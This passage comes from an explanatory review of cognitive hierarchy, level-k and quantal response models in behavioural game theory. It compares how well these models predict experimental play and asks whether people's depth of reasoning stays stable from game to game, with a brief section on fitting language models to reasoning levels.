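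One game that Camerer and colleagues picked as typical of the second group shows why the CH model predicts better than equilibrium. The column player can choose R, which pays her 1 or 0, and the row player can choose B, which pays her −1 or 0. In equilibrium, players choose each of these options 67% of the time. In the experiment, 83% of column players chose R. The CH model predicts 84%, since everyone above level 0 prefers R. Only 28% of row players chose B. The CH model predicts 50%, because level-2 players expect R and respond with B. That is closer than the equilibrium prediction but still much too high.

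The paper's log-likelihoods make the CH model look far better than this. For the Stahl–Wilson games they are −458 for CH and −1,823 for Nash. A Nash prediction gives many options a probability of zero, so a single unexpected choice would make the whole data set impossible. Camerer and colleagues avoided this by giving non-equilibrium choices a fixed probability of 0.0001, so each such choice lowers the log-likelihood by about 9.2. Suppose 80% of people pick the equilibrium option out of three. Nash equilibrium would score −1.84 per choice on average, which is worse than the −1.10 for guessing at random. With an error rate estimated from the data, it would score −0.64. The squared errors don't have this problem with rare choices.

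Another weakness of the Stahl–Wilson row is that Camerer and colleagues estimated its common τ of 1.54 without the three games in which no level of their model chooses the equilibrium option. With those games included, the best common τ is 0, so no version of the model with a single τ beats random choice on the whole set.

### What a forecast is worth

Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much money a player would have earned against the subjects' real choices by best responding to each theory's forecast. A theory's "economic value" is this amount minus what the subjects earned on average. The largest possible value goes to a player who knows exactly how everyone else will choose. The CH forecasts used a τ from the other data sets.

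| Data set | Average earned | Earned with a perfect forecast | Share of the possible gain, CH | Share of the possible gain, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 195 | 243 | 26% | 10% |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 586 | 664 | 71% | 39% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 264 | 306 | 52% | 35% |
| Games with randomised equilibria | 328 | 708 | 35% | −4% |

With the entry games included, the CH model's share of the possible gain runs from 17% to 71% and that of Nash equilibrium from −4% to 39%. At −4%, a player who trusted equilibrium theory would have earned slightly less than an average subject. The positive figures for Nash are also evidence against it, because if people were playing the equilibrium, nobody could gain by best-responding to it and its economic value would be zero. CH advice was better in all five data sets, but in three of them it captured less than 40% of the possible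 gain.

### Ten data sets and six models

None of these comparisons included QRE. Wright and Leyton-Brown went through the 1,805 papers that cited the founding papers on QRE and on models of limited reasoning, and found only nine that compared more than one of the main models. None of the nine included Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then ran the comparison themselves. They pooled ten published data sets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and fitted each model to about nine tenths of the games. They scored it by the probability it gave to the choices in the remaining tenth. They repeated this until every game had served as a test game, and ran the whole procedure ten times with different random splits. Testing on unseen games shows which models overfit. Within a data set, the models ranked the same on fitted games as on unseen games only 45% of the time.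 One variant ranked fifth on fitted games and fourteenth on unseen ones.

The study compared level-k, Poisson-CH, QRE, noisy introspection, Stahl and Wilson's model and Nash equilibrium with error. In the last, each player follows an equilibrium but chooses at random with some probability, which Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated from the data. Without these random choices, equilibrium would have failed because in 82% of the games somebody chose an option that no equilibrium allows. For games with several equilibria, the researchers recorded how well the best, worst and average equilibrium predicted play.

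Stahl and Wilson's model did best overall. Level-k and Poisson-CH were about equal in most data sets, so it made little difference whether players were assumed to respond to one lower level or to all of them when their choices were otherwise nearly exact. QRE and noisy introspection beat both in five data sets and lost to both in about as many, including the pooled data set. Models did no better on data from studies designed to test them, so what the original studies were designed to test did not drive these results.

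Nash equilibrium with error predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two data sets, Stahl and Wilson's from 1995 and that of Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Its best estimate on the pooled data puts well over half of the weight on random choice, so equilibrium itself isn't explaining much. It did better in one group of games, which their designers had selected because people play them close to equilibrium.

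QRE predicted better than the level models in some cases and worse in others, which suggested to Wright and Leyton-Brown that people reason in few steps and also make fewer mistakes when mistakes would lower their payoffs more. Stahl and Wilson's model has both features, which would explain why it predicted best. But it has five parameters, and one took a strange value, since level-2 players seemed to think that level-1 players were far more erratic than they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore compared 29 versions of the model, with different assumptions about the highest level, the players' precisions and what players believe about each other.

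They ended up recommending a noisy version of the Poisson-CH model. Each player above level 0 gives a logit response with the same precision λ and knows both that precision and the true relative shares of the levels below her. The pooled data give a τ of 1.12 and, with payoffs in cents, a λ of 0.20. In the invented game, a level-2 player with these values expects 51% of the others to play A, 29% to play B and 20% to play C. She picks B 65% of the time and A 34%. She doesn't need to underestimate anyone's precision, because the random level-0 players already lead her to expect erratic play.

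In the next table, a score of 90 means the unseen choices were 10⁹⁰ times as probable under the model as under random choice.

| Model | Parameters | Score on the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only, noisy | 2 | 87.4 |
| Poisson-CH, exact best responses | 1 | about 90 |
| Noisy Poisson model, level-k beliefs | 2 | 106.9 |
| Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model | 5 | 108.7 |
| Noisy Poisson model, CH beliefs | 2 | 110.5 |
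| Highest-scoring variant | 7 | 113.5 |

Adding noise to the Poisson-CH model greatly improved its predictions, although Camerer and colleagues had found that noise generally helped only a little. The third and fifth rows differ only in what players believe about the others, so they give the cleanest comparison of the two founding ideas. The model with CH beliefs predicted better, but the difference was small next to the effect of noise. The seven-parameter variant scored higher still, although its results varied much more from one random split to the next.

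Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates also contradict the advice to set τ at 1.5. Their introduction gives the 99% interval for τ in the ordinary Poisson-CH model as 0.51 to 0.59, the range mentioned earlier, but both passages on the estimation itself give 0.70 to 0.76. The second range is more likely to be correct, and 1.5 is far outside both. The median estimate was below 1 in eight of the ten data sets, and only the small 1994 Stahl–Wilson set, at 1.43, supported the advice. The estimate fell to 0.22 in the four games with more than five options per player, so the low figure is not just a result of players having few options.

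Using Stahl and Wilson's model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that 32% of players are level-0, with an interval of 29% to 35%. The noisy CH model gives about the same share. Both estimates conflict with the common view that level-0 players exist mainly in other players' beliefs. Wright and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that the share could be high because the models leave something out and classify behaviour they can't explain as level-0. But they had allowed for mistakes separately and still found many level-0 players, so they think researchers should take non-strategic behaviour seriously. They also cite Burchardi and Penczynski, who examined how subjects reasoned in a single game and put the share between 20% and 42%.

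### How the CH model follows from a kind of QRE

QRE and the CH model are related. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) starts from a QRE and lets players differ in precision, so that some are more careful than others. If everyone knows the true distribution of precision, the result is still an ordinary kind of equilibrium. If instead each player cannot imagine anyone much more precise than herself, her beliefs leave out more sophisticated players, as they do in the CH model.

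The CH model appears as a limiting case in four steps:

1. Allow only the precisions 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on. A player with precision kγ is a "level-k" player.
2. Let her believe that everyone else has a lower precision than hers, in the true relative proportions.
3. Let γ grow without limit. Players with precision 0 still choose at random. Level-1 players think that everyone else chooses at random, and they now pick the best response almost every time. Level-2 players therefore face nearly the same mixture as in the CH model, and they also pick the best response to it almost every time. The argument climbs from level to level in this way, and the levels too high for it to reach contain a negligible share of players.
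4. Give the levels Poisson shares. The predictions then come as close as one likes to those of the Poisson-CH model.

The proof covers almost all finite games. It leaves out those in which some level faces an exact tie between two best options.

A hierarchy in the data doesn't prove that people differ in how many steps they think, because the same pattern can arise when people differ in how carefully they respond to payoffs and underestimate how careful others are. Researchers still need to test whether people judge others correctly or assume others are less sophisticated than themselves, and whether people who think ahead still make mistakes.

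To test this, Rogers and colleagues ran 17 matrix games with 74 students at Caltech and UCLA. Twelve were versions of Stahl and Wilson's 1995 games, and four contained the same option more than once. The students made 1,210 choices.

In one of the Stahl–Wilson games, 63% of students picked the equilibrium option, C. That option always pays between 43 and 53, while the other two pay between 11 and 91. QRE predicts 64% for C. No τ above zero fits this game better than random guessing, so the fitted CH model predicts that a third of students pick each option.

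A second game reverses the result. The row player earns 50 if she picks Up and the column player picks Left, and 10 or 20 otherwise. The researchers listed Down twice and Right twice. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time. The students chose Up 78% of the time and Left 71%, and each is the best choice against a random opponent. The CH model predicts 73% and 50%, and QRE predicts 51% and 33%. A noisy player in QRE treats each copy as a separate option, so an option listed twice is chosen more often. Economists know this flaw from models of commuters, which wrongly predict that more people will take the bus if half the buses are painted another colour.

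The table gives the overall result as a share of the distance, in log-likelihood, from random guessing to a perfect description of the totals.

| Model | Parameters fitted to each game separately | One set of parameters for all 17 games |
|---|---|---|
| CH | 82% | 33% |
| QRE | 71% | 50% |
| QRE with varying precision, correct beliefs | 72% | 53% |
| QRE with varying precision, downward-looking beliefs | 86% | 60% |

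The CH model fits better than QRE when τ is estimated separately for each game, but much worse when one τ is used for all games. The separate estimates range from 0 to 13.9, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that τ describes a population. Part of the problem is that the CH model's predictions can jump when τ changes slightly. In the invented game, raising τ from 1.50 to 1.53 makes level-3 players switch from B to A and higher-level players switch from A to B, for a net shift of six percentage points from B to A.

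QRE with downward-looking beliefs fits best in both columns, though it has twice as many parameters as plain QRE or CH. Its common τ is 1.57, compared with 0.53 for CH alone. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar rise, from about 0.73 to 1.12, when they added noise. Both results are consistent with the earlier point that ordinary mistakes lower the estimated τ in a model without noise.

In most individual games, QRE and the CH model were hard to tell apart. Their log-likelihoods differed by five points or more in only five of the 17 games. Rogers and colleagues noticed that the CH model, like QRE, usually predicts that players choose options with higher payoffs more often, although nothing in the model requires this. The CH model fitted badly only in games where it did not predict this.

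They found a clearer difference in a betting game with four equally likely states, A to D. Player 1 learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 learns the state if it is A or D, and otherwise learns only that it is B or C. Each can bet or decline, and if both bet, one wins what the other loses. Player 2 loses in A, so she declines there. If player 1 learns "A or B", she can win only in A, so she should decline too. Player 2 then can't win when she learns "B or C", so she should decline, and player 1 should therefore decline when she learns "C or D". Two rational players who trust each other's reasoning would never both bet.

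The students bet about 45% of the time when they heard "B or C". When player 2 knew the state, she was almost always right, betting 5.5% of the time in A and 96.7% in D. QRE predicts 12.9% and 78.7%, which is far too noisy for such easy decisions. The CH model predicts 2.3% and 97.7% but puts the harder cases in the wrong order. The combined model fitted best, with a log-likelihood of −1,024, against −1,052 for QRE and −1,074 for CH.

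### Neural networks as a yardstick

A flexible statistical model can show how much all these models might be missing. In *Deep learning for predicting human strategic behavior* (2016), Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built GameNet, which keeps the noisy CH structure but uses a neural network to learn how level-0 players choose. It predicted much better than the version with random level-0 players. Oddly, it predicted best with no higher levels, meaning no players who reason about what others will do.

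d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, explain why. They prove that GameNet's level-0 network can itself work out a response to another player. It can find the option that offers the opponent her highest possible payoff and then give a logit response to it. The network was free to do the reasoning that the higher levels were supposed to do, so GameNet's success without levels was no evidence against steps of reasoning.

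d'Eon and colleagues' own system, ElementaryNet, combines the two players' payoffs in each cell into a single number before passing the game to the network. The network therefore can't use the opponent's payoffs to predict her choice and then use the player's own payoffs to choose a reply. They prove that such a network can't represent a noisy best response to any opponent who reliably prefers an option that is much better whatever the other player does.

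The systems were trained on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies and tested on games held back from training. ElementaryNet predicted as well as GameNet when higher levels were added, but without them it did worse than even the simple noisy CH model with random level-0 players. A rule that doesn't respond to the opponent's likely play therefore can't fully capture people's choices. A version that stopped at level 1 predicted as well as one that went up to level 3, so the number of higher levels mattered little.

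The fitted versions put over 70% of people at level 0, compared with 33% in models where level-0 players choose at random. Level-0 players in the fitted versions instead follow a rule that may use everyone's payoffs but doesn't involve predicting what anyone will do. Much of what the simpler models count as mistakes in strategic reasoning may be non-strategic choice.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025) has the largest data set so far. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated 2,416 games with two options per player, and 4,900 people each played about 20 online without feedback, making 93,460 choices in total. They scored each model by how much of the gap between random guessing and a neural network trained on the same data it closed. Nash equilibrium closed 22% of the gap, while a model of a level-1 player with logit noise and some dislike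 of risk closed 82%.

The remaining 18 points are systematic, since the network also predicts them in games it was not trained on. To explain them, Zhu and colleagues kept the reasoning model but let small networks set its parameters for each game. They first put everyone at level 2 and varied only the noise in players' own choices and the noise players expect in others' choices. This model reached 96%. Also letting the mix of levels vary, to allow for differences between games in how far people reason, raised this to 97%. The noise in people's own choices mattered more than their beliefs about others' noise.

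Choices followed expected payoffs less closely in games that the fitted model rates as complex. Zhu and colleagues built an index of this complexity from features such as the spread of the payoffs, how unequal they are between the players, and the number of steps to equilibrium. People tended to think longer in games that scored higher on the index, though the correlation was weak (0.21, and 0.23 in a second experiment with new games and new people). People in the second experiment also felt less sure of their choices in complex games.

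The study predicted play well with fixed levels, but its two-option games are poorly suited to detecting differences in depth because different levels often make the same choice. A level-1 player only has to pick the row with the higher average payoff, which she could do without thinking about the other player. Zhu and colleagues also predicted the share of people choosing each option, not what each person did from game to game, so their results can't show whether the population contains distinct types.

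### Language models

Researchers have also started to use the CH model as a benchmark for AI language models. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, told copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths and chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in one game. They then used this mixture to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. In the average game it gave 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the CH model did, and 1.38 times as much as a symmetric Nash equilibrium, so the CH model seems to have done no better than equilibrium on these games. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, fitted levels to the choices of six language models in 15 games. The average Poisson level ranged from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o. Showing the models the history of earlier rounds raised the levels, and letting them discuss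 the game with an adviser beforehand lowered most of them. These estimates have the same problems as estimates for people. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, every player above level 0 defects, so a language model that cooperates on purpose gets the same level as one that chooses at random.

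## Does a person's level stay the same from game to game?

The level-k and CH models give each person a level and have no rule for changing it. Potamites and Schotter, in *Endogenous Cognitive Types*, write that a reader of this literature comes away thinking that a person's type is "predetermined before he comes into the lab" and is the same in every game. Researchers can test this idea in three versions:

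- **Stable shares:** the proportion of people at each level is about the same in different games.
- **Stable ranking:** people may reason further in some games than in others, but if Anne's level is higher than Bob's in one game, it is not lower in another.
- **Fixed levels:** each person has the same level in every game.

Fixed levels would guarantee the other two kinds of stability. Shares can stay stable while individuals change levels, for example if Anne drops from level 2 to level 1 and Bob moves the other way. A researcher who uses a τ of 1.5 to predict a new game only has to assume stable shares, and Camerer and colleagues point out that their model does not require τ to be the same in every game. Sorting people into types from all their choices together, as Stahl and Wilson did, requires assuming that levels are fixed, at least within the experiment.

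Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, describe an early check by Stahl and Wilson, who estimated each person's type from nine of their 1995 games and compared it with her choices in the other three. Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of the 48 people as stable, but their test required only that the three remaining choices leave at least a 15% probability that she was the same type. That is lower than the 20% chance of picking the right type at random from the five.

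### Two families of games

Georganas and colleagues ran a stricter test with 116 students at Ohio State University, who each played ten games without feedback. Six were two-person guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and four were new "undercutting" games. In one of these, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks more than 4, or by picking exactly one less when the other picks 4 or less. A level-1 player picks 4, the best choice against a random opponent. Level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and all higher levels pick 1, which is the equilibrium.

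The researchers then compared levels across pairs of games. The next table also includes their reanalysis of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. The last two columns leave out pairs of people who tied in either game.

| Games compared | Same person, same level | Expected if levels were random | Higher-level player stays higher | Players swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% | 45% | 13% |
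| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| Undercutting with guessing | 27% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Two guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data | 42% | 32% | 27% | 15% |

Levels were fairly steady in the undercutting games, where 39% of students had the same level in all four. In the guessing games, 6% had the same level in all six, and another 31% had the same level in four or five. But nearly everyone who was this consistent was at level 1, which is weak evidence that levels are stable. A level-1 player expects her partner's guess to be anywhere in the range, so small mistakes reduce her expected payoff only slightly, and a wide range of guesses therefore fits level 1 under the logit formula. Random guesses would mostly be classified as level 1 too.

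A student's level in the undercutting games did not help predict her level in the guessing games. Students' rankings did not carry over either. If Anne had a higher level than Bob in one family of games, Bob was slightly more likely than Anne to have the higher level in the other.

The share of players at each level was not stable across all the games either. Level-1 players made up 28% to 33% of the group in every undercutting game, but 37% to 71% in the guessing games. The share at level 0 ranged from 1% to 43%.

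Some of this instability must be measurement error, since most of these levels rest on a single choice. But when Georganas and colleagues simulated a population with fixed levels, including level-0 players whom the method sometimes misclassifies, only about one pair swapped order for every eleven that kept it. In the guessing games, almost as many pairs swapped order as kept it. Using several games for each estimate made levels more stable in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, though never as stable as in the simulation, and it didn't help with the new data.

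The instructions may explain why the two sets of guessing games gave different results. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects read 19 screens and could take part only if they correctly worked out best replies for themselves and for their partners. The Ohio students read five pages, took no test, and less often chose the exact number a level predicts. Crawford and colleagues defend such tests, arguing that people outside the laboratory usually understand how their payoffs arise. Georganas and colleagues think the test may itself prompt people to reason in levels. In their view, level-k reasoning is one of many rules of thumb people have, and some games and instructions bring it out.

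### Changing one player's payoffs at a time

The estimates above depend on a statistical model of mistakes. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, designed games in which inconsistency would be visible in the raw choices. According to an earlier draft, 224 students in Valencia each played 20 games without feedback, four from each of five classes.

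One class is the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200, in steps of 10. Both receive the lower claim. Whoever claimed less also gets a bonus, and whoever claimed more pays a penalty. Each player has her own figure for the bonus and penalty, either 20 or 80. With either figure, the best reply to any claim above 110 is to claim 10 less. The next table shows the level-k model's predictions if level-0 players claim at random.

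| Her own bonus and penalty | The other player's | Level 1 claims | Level 2 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160 or 170 | 150 or 160 |
| 80 | 20 | 110 | 150 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 or 170 | 110 |
| 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 |

A level-1 player reacts strongly to her own figure and ignores the other player's, while a level-2 player reacts strongly to the other player's figure and hardly at all to her own. (The difference between 150 and 160 arises only because level-1 players are indifferent between two claims.) Levels 3 and 4 repeat the pattern. A person with a fixed level should therefore respond to only one of the two figures.

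Cooper and colleagues used a lenient test and a strict test in the three classes of games with this structure. A person passed the lenient test for level 1 if her choice moved in the predicted direction both times her own figure changed. To pass the strict test, she also had to show no level-2 reaction when the other player's figure changed. The tests for level 2 were the same, with the two figures swapped.

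| | Passed lenient test | Passed strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 in a given class | Just over half | About a fifth |
| Level 1 in all three classes | Under a quarter | 1 person |
| Level 2 in a given class | Under a fifth | Almost nobody |
| Level 2 in all three classes | 1 person | Nobody |

The students weren't choosing at random. Even in the last two classes, when they were presumably most tired, 92% and 98% of choices avoided any option that was worse than another no matter what the opponent did.

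The strict test is harder on the CH model than on the level-k model. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player in the CH model thinks 40% of the others claim at random, so her own figure affects her claim. She claims 160 when both figures are 20, and 150 when only hers is raised to 80. The strict test would count this change as a level-1 reaction and fail her, although her level stayed the same. She would pass the lenient test in this game, but that helps the CH model very little, because only one person passed the lenient test as a level-2 player in all three classes.

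A person might also have a fixed level and make mistakes. To allow for this, Cooper and colleagues fitted a model with noisy responses. They estimated that 43% of people drew a new level for every game, 46% drew a new level for every class of games, and only 11% kept the same level throughout.

The draft concludes that a person's depth of reasoning is partly random, like many other choices. The published article argues that the inconsistency is hard to explain by random choice, confusion, low ability, changing incentives or changing beliefs about other people's levels. It proposes a model based on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose odds are unknown.

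### First attempts and second attempts

Levels could also be useful if they predicted how people learn. A player who thinks further ahead at the start might respond more cleverly to what others have done. Iriberri and Garcia-Pola (2019), in *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games*, tested this with 198 students in Spain. Each student made 14 decisions without feedback, in games with three options per player. She then made the same decisions again, this time seeing what she and her new opponent had each chosen in the first part.

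In the first part, 60% of students followed what the researchers call a naive rule, a group that includes level-1 players and people who chase the highest payoff or avoid the lowest. Another 36% were at level 2. In the second part, 57% ignored their opponent's earlier choice and repeated their own, while 28% chose the best reply to the opponent's earlier choice. Few expected their opponent to adapt as well and replied accordingly.

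The two classifications were unrelated. Level-2 players were about as likely as naive players to repeat their earlier choices, and about as likely to reply to the opponent's. This counts against the idea that a level measures general strategic skill, but it was not a direct test of fixed levels, since replying to a known past choice is a different task from predicting an unknown one.

### Changing the opponents

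If a person's level changes from game to game, it matters whether it changes for a reason. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, ran the 2/3 beauty contest in university classrooms with 329 students and varied whom the students played against. Some played in groups of eight with other undergraduates. Others played against either seven economics graduate students trained in such games or seven computers that picked numbers at random. The researchers sorted the guesses using Nagel's intervals around the level-k numbers.

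| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 49% | – | – | – |
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Against the computers, the best guess is 31.8 for anyone who can take at least one step of reasoning, so students who could reason further should all look like level-1 players. About half the students took at least one step in each condition. The opponents mainly affected how many steps those students took.

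The graduate students are hard to fit into either founding model, because in those models no player can imagine an opponent at a higher level than her own. Agranov and colleagues suggest a fix in which each undergraduate assumes that the graduate students are one level above her. A level-1 undergraduate, who would normally guess 33, then expects them to guess 22 and guesses about 15 herself. A level-2 undergraduate, who would normally guess 22, guesses about 10.

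If the students classified at levels 1 to 3 all reasoned like this, the average guess would fall by about 7.5 points, close to the actual drop of 6.5. The individual guesses fit less well. A quarter of the students would have moved from level 1 to a guess near 15, but only 5% guessed there. Many still guessed near 33 or 22, while 10% guessed below 1, which nobody had done against other undergraduates. The drop in the average seems to come largely from a minority who decided that trained economists would play the equilibrium.

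The researchers also had 54 students choose a number against each of eight groups of seven opponents, ranging from all computers to all graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. Slightly more than half of the 54 seemed to choose at random, and the rest adjusted their guesses to their opponents.

Georganas and colleagues saw a similar effect in only one of their two families of games. Their students took five short quizzes, then played each game against a random opponent, against the highest scorer and against the lowest scorer. They played at higher levels against the highest scorer than against the lowest in the undercutting games, but the opponent made no difference in the guessing games. Neither the students' quiz scores nor their own levels predicted who would adjust.

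### Stakes and practice

The original CH paper contains hints that a person's depth of reasoning changes with circumstances. Camerer and colleagues compared two versions of a beauty contest with an equilibrium of 72, one played for $1 per person per round and the other for $4. Their results table lists τ as 2.0 at low stakes and 4.9 at high stakes. (The text gives 2.51 and 5.01, without explaining the difference.) They took this as a clue that people weigh the benefits of further thought against its costs.

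The evidence is weak. Only 14 people played for the high stakes, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap. The average guess was 61.0 at high stakes and 54.8 at low stakes, but each step moves the guess only a little closer to 72, so a modest change in guesses produces a large change in τ.

Practice seems to matter even without feedback. When Camerer and colleagues had students play 22 games in a row, the average number of steps rose by about 0.7 between the first and second halves, nearly half of their recommended τ. Levels are therefore not strictly fixed, but the ranking of people was more stable. According to Georganas and colleagues, Camerer told them that a person's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6 across games of a similar kind.

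Other unpublished results also suggest that a person's level can change with the situation. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ below 1 in games where a player must infer what an opponent knows from the opponent's choice, which presumably takes more mental effort. Asking people to state their beliefs about others sometimes raised their level.

### The 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which players' levels are unusually easy to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20.

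Someone who does not think about the other player can take 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, which pays 39. She would also ask for 19 if she expected the other to choose at random. In the level-k model, level 2 then asks for 18, level 3 for 17, and so on. The arithmetic is easy. There is no equilibrium without randomising, because the best reply to 11 is 20, so the reasoning has no obvious end point. Cooper and colleagues report that about four in five of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects asked for 17 or more, which fits at most three steps of reasoning.

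The game distinguishes levels less well under the CH model. With τ at 1.5, levels 2, 3 and 4 all ask for 18, because they believe at least a third of the other players are at level 1.

### When is another step worth taking?

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models a player who acts as if she weighs the value of each further step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. The value depends on the game's payoffs, and the effort is lower for players who are better at thinking about games. She stops at the first step that isn't worth the effort.

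Suppose a player of the 11–20 game values each step of reasoning by the most it could add to her payoff. If she plans to ask for 19 and realises that the other player may do the same, switching to 18 would give her 38 instead of 19, a gain of 19. Every later step can also gain her 19, since she gives up 1 to win 20. Suppose the mental effort of successive steps is as bad for her as losing 5, 15, 30, 60 and 100. She takes two steps and stops, because the effort of the third, 30, is greater than the possible gain of 19. If the bonus rises from 20 to 80, each step can gain her 79, and she takes four.

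A player's depth of reasoning sets only an upper limit on the level her choice reveals. If she has taken four steps but thinks her opponent will stop after one and ask for 19, she asks for 18 and looks like a level-2 player. If she thinks he has reasoned further than she has, she cannot work out what he will do, so she asks for 16, the lowest number she has reached. Raising only the opponent's bonus can also change her choice, because she may expect him to think harder, but she still cannot go beyond the steps she has worked out herself.

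Alaoui and Penta tested the model with variants of the 11–20 game, changing the payoffs, the opponents, and what players thought their opponents believed about them. They report in the published version (2016) that the results strongly support the model. Cooper and colleagues' results agree on one point, since their subjects were more likely to use a higher level when it would have paid more. But incentives alone did not make people consistent.

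Nobody can observe the cost of a step directly, so a researcher could explain any stopping point by choosing suitable costs. Researchers can therefore test the model mainly by changing the stakes or the opponent. If the costs stay the same, higher stakes should never make a person think less, and a stronger opponent should never make her choice look less sophisticated.

### A limit on reasoning or a belief about others?

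A player's level depends on what she expects of others as well as on what she can work out, which helps to explain why it changes from game to game. Her ability probably doesn't change between two games in the same hour, but her beliefs about her opponent easily could. The students who guessed near 0 against the graduate students must have been able to do so against other undergraduates. In Jin's ring games, beliefs seem to have limited some people's levels, while ability limited others'.

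A high level is better evidence about a person's ability than a low one, because it shows that she could reason that far, unless she made the choice by chance. Comparisons between groups are also ambiguous. If game theorists guess lower than students in a beauty contest, they may be better at reasoning, or they may expect the other players to reason further.

Changing beliefs can't account for all the inconsistency, though. Cooper and colleagues' subjects changed levels between games that differed in a single number, although they had no obvious reason to think differently of their opponents. The subjects also filled in the four games of each class at the same time, on paper, so they could compare them.

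### Do abler people have higher levels?

If a person's level depends partly on ability, tests of ability should predict it. The results are mixed. Cooper and colleagues cite Gill and Prowse (2016), who gave people a 60-question visual-pattern test before they played and found that higher scorers reasoned through more steps. Gill and Rosokha later found the same with a shorter test. Georganas and colleagues cite Burnham and others (2009), who found that people with high scores on a 20-minute test guessed closer to 0 in a beauty contest, while low scorers averaged close to 50.

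Scores on Georganas and colleagues' own quizzes mostly did not predict people's levels. The quizzes covered general intelligence, memory for strings of digits, reading emotions from photographs of eyes, questions with tempting wrong answers, and a bidding problem. In the undercutting games, people at levels 0 and 1 were worse at reading emotions, which makes sense if they think less about other people's minds. Memory scores did not differ significantly between levels in either family of games, although Camerer and colleagues used limits on working memory to justify the Poisson distribution of levels.

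Level-2 players earned the most, more than players at higher levels, because most people in these games were at level 1. In the guessing games, level-2 players also had the highest scores on the questions with tempting wrong answers. An able player who judges the others correctly will therefore often look like a level-2 player, which makes it hard to find a simple link between ability and level.

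Cooper and colleagues gave their subjects a 15-question version of the pattern test. High scorers used higher levels more often, but they were no more consistent from game to game than low scorers, so the inconsistency is hard to attribute to people misunderstanding the games. Ability seems to raise the odds that a person will reason at a high level in a given game, without fixing her level across games.

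### Can the model survive if people switch levels?

Cooper and colleagues found little consistency in individuals' levels, but they also offer the best defence of the model. Economists usually want to predict how a group will behave, and for this it doesn't matter which people are at level 2 as long as about the same number are. When the researchers fitted their model to four of their five classes of games, it predicted the group's choices in the fifth well. In the version of the 11–20 game closest to the original, the choices also looked much like those in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, although hardly anyone kept a fixed level.

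This defence depends on the shares staying stable, but they are only roughly stable. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games, and half of the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. The model puts 38% of people at level 0 at the lower value and 11% at the higher value. Cooper and colleagues attribute their success partly to the similarity of their five classes of games. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the level-1 share nearly doubled from one game to another, so shares from one game would have been a poor guide to the next.

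Switching levels also affects published estimates. Researchers usually have people play many games and assume that each person keeps one level throughout. When Cooper and colleagues imposed this assumption on their own data, the estimated levels rose modestly. The estimated noise rose a great deal, because people's changes of level were counted as mistakes.

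## Do people think in the steps the models describe?

A model can predict what people choose without describing how they think. In the 2/3 beauty contest, for example, two different ways of reasoning lead to a guess of 22. But cognitive hierarchy models are also meant to describe how people think, with each person beginning with a simple picture of the others and then taking a few steps of working out best replies.

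The claim that people think in the steps the models describe could be wrong in three ways. People may not start by imagining that others choose at random. They may not work out best replies to what they expect others to do. Or they may reason in these steps, but researchers may assign them the wrong levels.

### Random play as a placeholder

The usual assumption that level-0 players choose at random is a weak account of how people think, though it is convenient because researchers can apply it to any game without knowing anything about it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, give the example of an option that always pays every player very little. Few people would pick it as often as the other options, or expect anyone else to.

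A poor assumption about how level-0 players choose distorts the predictions for every higher level, so a model can describe the steps of people's reasoning correctly and still mispredict their choices.

### Hide-and-seek

In some games, random play by others gives higher-level players no reason to prefer one choice over another. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller studied one such game in the 1990s. A hider puts a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. A seeker opens one box and wins the prize if it is there. Otherwise the hider keeps it. In equilibrium, both players pick each box a quarter of the time, so the seeker wins a quarter of the time.

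In the experiments, both hiders and seekers picked the third box most often. Seekers picked it even more often than hiders, so seekers won more than a quarter of the time. Rubinstein and his co-authors took this as a sign of little or no strategic thinking, since a hider drawn to the third box should realise that the seeker may be drawn to it too.

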